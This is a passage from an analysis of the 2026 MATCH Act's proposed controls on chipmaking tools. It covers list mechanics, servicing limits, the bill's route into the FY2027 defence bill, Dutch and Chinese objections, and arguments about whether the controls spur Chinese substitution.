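Beyond its minimum list, the MATCH Act would cover any tool if officials find that no "country of concern" produces it "in high volume and with capabilities comparable" to a foreign product. This resembles the foreign-availability test that ended the etching control in 2015, but a finding that China makes a tool would only keep that tool from being added. It would not remove anything from the minimum list.

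For example, AMEC probably makes a gate-metal deposition machine that passes 3B001.d.8. Even if AMEC sold hundreds of these machines and factories found them as good as foreign ones, d.8 would remain on the list. BIS can normally delete a paragraph by regulation, but ChinaTalk argues that no future administration could reverse the new controls on its own. The bill would expire after five years.

The minimum list also refers to the entries as they stood on 1 January 2026. BIS has corrected errors in such paragraphs before, but a correction made after that date might not change what the law requires.

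For tools outside the minimum list, the outcome depends heavily on which product officials use for comparison. The first two versions specified the one sold by "the global market leader". The June version specifies the product sold by the United States and allied supplier countries, which could mean their best machine or an ordinary one.

AMEC's deep-hole etcher probably falls short of Lam's best, which etches deeper, so officials who used that machine as the benchmark would control deep-hole etchers. If they instead used an older Lam machine that still sells well, AMEC's might be good enough, and American firms could go on selling such etchers to unrestricted factories.

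The bill does not define "high volume", and the number of deep-hole etchers AMEC has built is not public.

Officials would review the list every year and could take confidential evidence from companies. Lam and Applied Materials know much about their Chinese rivals because they compete for the same orders. But they would gain from a finding that a Chinese tool is comparable, so officials would also need evidence from factories that use both American and Chinese tools.

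### Parts, servicing and Chinese toolmakers

The bill can cover a very broad range of items, including foreign products with any controlled American content and products containing a chip made with American technology or equipment. Almost any modern machine and many of its electronic parts qualify, but a ceramic plate or simple valve made entirely in Japan might not.

In the June version, the plants treated most strictly include those that make advanced-node chips and those of any Chinese toolmaker. Sending a covered item to one of them would require a licence, with a presumption of denial. AMEC can currently buy American parts more easily than Naura, which is on the Entity List, and this would largely remove that advantage.

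Officials would also have to consider country-wide controls on particular components. The bill's examples include electrostatic chucks, lasers, optics, radio-frequency generators and impedance matching networks, which are circuits that stop power from reflecting back out of a plasma. These controls would affect AMEC whether or not its finished machine passed BIS's limits on etchers.

The bill also refers to SMIC, CXMT and YMTC through an earlier law. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* counted five designated companies in the introduced version, which also named Huawei and Hua Hong, another Chinese foundry. The later versions drop both names and a long clause on affiliates and joint ventures.

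SMIC would lose the most if officials followed the presumption of denial, because BIS has approved many sales to it, probably for older production lines. The later versions make no exception for SMIC's older plants.

CXMT's position is less clear. The bill covers the three companies' plants if American buyer or end-use rules restricted them on 1 January 2026, but the wording is ambiguous about whether the rules must have restricted the company or the individual plant. If they must have restricted the plant, a CXMT factory that makes only older DRAM could still buy ordinary American tools.

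Servicing includes repairs, installation, software updates, training and remote advice on a process. The first version would have barred all such work on covered items in the listed plants. The later versions require a licence, and applications are judged by the same standard as those for exports. Restricting servicing could do more immediate damage than banning new machines, because China's advanced factories already own many foreign tools.

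### From committee to the defence bill

AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026) lists 19 Republican and nine Democratic cosponsors and records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April. Pete Ricketts introduced the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* with fellow Republican Jim Risch and Democrats Andy Kim and Chuck Schumer.

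Neither bill had reached a floor vote by late July, so supporters turned to the annual defence bill. On 15 July, Senator Banks's office reproduced a news report that a Senate amendment would include the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips (*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defence bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026).

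The outcome remained uncertain until the second week of December. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, thought the proposal was too broad and might slip to the next year. A day later, The Business Times reported that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had agreed to include it. The newspaper attributed the new momentum to bipartisan anger at Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, over the alleged diversion of chips to China. The dispute over chip smuggling thus helped a bill about manufacturing equipment, a largely separate issue.

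The final text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) is dated 8 December. Gallego was still asking for amendments that week, so the final MATCH provisions may be narrower than the June version.

The later versions also lengthen the allies' deadline from 150 days to 240 and cut the possible extension from 90 days to 60. If the president signed a law with those terms on 31 December 2026, the deadline would fall on 28 August 2027, or on 27 October with the full extension.

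Chinese factories could use those ten months to stockpile, a risk noted in the bill. At the 2024 rate of about 90 immersion machines a year, they could buy another 74 before the final deadline. The number would probably be lower because ASML now depends less on China, but even half that many would exceed the roughly 20 machines Shanghai Aishengna plans to make in 2027.

### European and Chinese objections

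The Dutch government objects mainly to Washington's claim to decide what a Dutch company may export. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" and a unilateral measure, according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma travelled to Washington to argue against the bill in the week the House finished the text. The Hague Insider's *Inside the Dutch lobby against the MATCH Act* (2026) describes a last-minute campaign in a political fight that seemed increasingly beyond Dutch control.

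The Netherlands still cooperated with Washington on chip supply chains while the dispute over ASML continued. Tom's Hardware reported that it joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance in that area.

Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November. According to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which cites Politico, EU trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". He also said European controls were effective, with no leakage.

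That may be true in the sense that companies followed European law, but the Americans' main complaint is about sales that European law allowed, which effective enforcement would not have stopped.

The economic stakes for the Netherlands are large. IO+ put Chinese customers at about a fifth of ASML's net revenue, down from 36% in 2024. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimated that the bill puts up to $9 billion of sales at risk. That is about equal to ASML's machine sales to China in all of 2024, so if it is an annual figure, it is probably close to a worst case. ASML could still sell dry machines to Chinese plants that the bill's strictest rules don't cover.

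China objected on similar grounds. In July, its embassy in Washington warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 7 April, China's State Council had issued regulations that allow countermeasures against foreign laws it considers unlawfully extraterritorial, so a Dutch or Japanese supplier that complied with Washington could face penalties in China.

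### What BIS changed on its own

BIS's changes were narrower. By August 2026, it had added components and lithography upgrades to the looser tier but had not raised or lowered any threshold for etching or deposition.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's larger action, the November rule on remote access to computing power, concerned chips. Besides restricting data centres, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. American-owned firms that meet reporting requirements are exempt.

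The rule could still make tools more important indirectly. It makes it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to show that a foreign factory is allowed to make advanced logic chips for them. Huawei obtained millions of processor dies from TSMC. If that route and rented computing power both become harder to use, Chinese companies will rely more on SMIC, and therefore on the machines SMIC can buy.

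### The case for wider controls

The bill's sponsors want to close "critical gaps" (Office of Rep. Michael Baumgartner, *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, 2026). Sales records support their complaint, since Tokyo Electron's sales to restricted Chinese companies rose while American toolmakers' sales to them fell. If the United States blocks a sale, the Chinese factory may buy the tool from Japan instead.

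Country-wide controls would also make it less important to know who the buyer is. If every buyer in China needs a licence, a front company gains much less by hiding its customer.

Supporters disagree more about how to get allies to join than about the goal. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, supports extending American jurisdiction if allies miss their deadline. Chen and Tozzi (2026), in *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, emphasise rallying partners. Coercion may work quickly because ASML and Tokyo Electron need American parts and customers. But it would also give them a reason to remove American technology from their products, which would reduce Washington's leverage over them later.

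The argument for restricting servicing is strong, but the evidence from YMTC is mixed, because the company has kept its older plants running without normal American support. If engineers from allied countries made that possible, ending their work would hurt YMTC much more than the American restrictions did. The effect would be smaller if YMTC has instead learned to repair the machines itself.

Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in April, "Without these tools, China can't make their own chips." That is close to true of the most advanced lithography, but too strong for etching and deposition, where Chinese factories already use domestic tools in volume.

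### The case for looser controls

American toolmakers have argued since the 2015 etching case that if a buyer can get a similar tool elsewhere, a control mainly reduces their sales. They would otherwise spend some of the lost revenue on research. Lost orders also give Chinese rivals production time, which those rivals say they badly need.

The House Select Committee's figures imply that the three big American toolmakers' annual sales to restricted Chinese firms fell by about $1 billion between 2022 and 2024. Applied Materials told investors in October 2025 that the rule on affiliates of listed companies, which BIS has since suspended, would cost it about $600 million in its next financial year.

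But Lam's revenue from China rose by about $1.9 billion in 2024, almost twice the three companies' combined loss from restricted buyers, so American sales to China as a whole did not collapse. Some of that increase probably came from factories stockpiling in case the rules tightened, so the controls may have brought some sales forward as well as preventing others.

It is harder to estimate how many sales Chinese toolmakers gained because of the controls. Soochow Securities estimates that their share of China's tool market rose by seven percentage points between 2017 and 2024. If the $38 billion that Chinese factories spent with the five largest foreign toolmakers was about 80% of the market, the whole market was worth about $47.5 billion and the seven-point rise was worth about $3.3 billion a year.

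That is a rough upper limit if the Chinese share would have held steady or risen without the controls. The controls cannot have caused the whole rise, because most of them began in October 2022. But the figure could grow quickly. Once a chipmaker has spent a year qualifying a Chinese etcher, it has less reason to switch back, even if the US lifts the control.

### What the controls caused and what Chinese policy caused

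In etching, American sales did not stop a Chinese competitor from emerging. BIS removed its control on etchers in 2016 and did not impose new country-wide limits until 2023, and for much of that time American firms could sell advanced etchers freely to most Chinese factories. AMEC still improved enough to claim TSMC's approval for one of its etchers by 2018.

But they may have kept it small, because Chinese chipmakers reportedly gave domestic suppliers few opportunities before the 2023 restrictions. Naura and AMEC already had machines to offer, and the controls gave them customers willing to tolerate early problems.

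The cases of YMTC and CXMT appear to support the same conclusion. YMTC, which is on the Entity List, reportedly turned to Chinese tools for much of its third plant, while CXMT, which was not listed, kept buying heavily from foreign toolmakers through 2024. But YMTC equipped that plant after Beijing had reportedly begun requiring 50% Chinese equipment, and the CXMT figures are older, so the comparison mixes the effects of American controls with those of Chinese policy.

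The 50% rule is the clearest sign that China wants to replace foreign tools with Chinese ones regardless of American policy. American controls probably strengthened support for the rule, but lifting them would not necessarily end it, because Chinese officials would remember that the United States could impose them again.

Technical difficulty also explains much about which foreign tools Chinese firms have replaced. Naura has reportedly done well in furnaces, which are among the easier tools to replace. Chinese firms sell very few advanced lithography or inspection machines, although foreign restrictions give their customers strong reasons to want them. Chinese firms have done better where machines are easier to make than where restrictions are tightest, which suggests that controls are not the main cause of substitution.

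The controls have therefore probably sped up the switch to domestic tools in etching and deposition, where Chinese firms already had working products. They have had less effect on China's ability to build tools that its engineers did not yet understand how to make. Controls on those tools can delay production for years, but they also increase the reward for Chinese companies that eventually succeed.

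### The case for fewer limits

A narrower policy would control the tools China cannot make and drop the limits its own tools already pass. American firms would recover sales, officials would have fewer applications to judge, and allies might accept a shorter list more readily. Tools for immersion lithography and for inspecting very small defects would be strong candidates to stay on the list.

"China makes this tool" can mean very different things in a factory. Suppose a Chinese etcher ruins 5% of chips at one step and an American one ruins 1%. A factory that has to use the Chinese etcher makes only about 4% fewer working chips than it would with the American one. With no etcher for that step, it would make none. On this comparison, a narrow list keeps most of the benefit of the controls.

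The answer changes if China's tools are slightly worse at many steps. With the same difference at ten steps, the factory loses about 34% of its working chips. Dropping all ten controls would let it recover that output, even though a Chinese machine is available for every step.

Officials cannot tell from an aspect ratio or a count of heating zones which situation Chinese factories are in. They would need yields from Chinese and foreign tools running the same step on the same product. Chinese chipmakers have little reason to share such data with Washington. If Samsung and SK Hynix did test AMEC's etchers in their Chinese plants, as Reuters' sources said, they may be among the few companies outside China's control that have this data.
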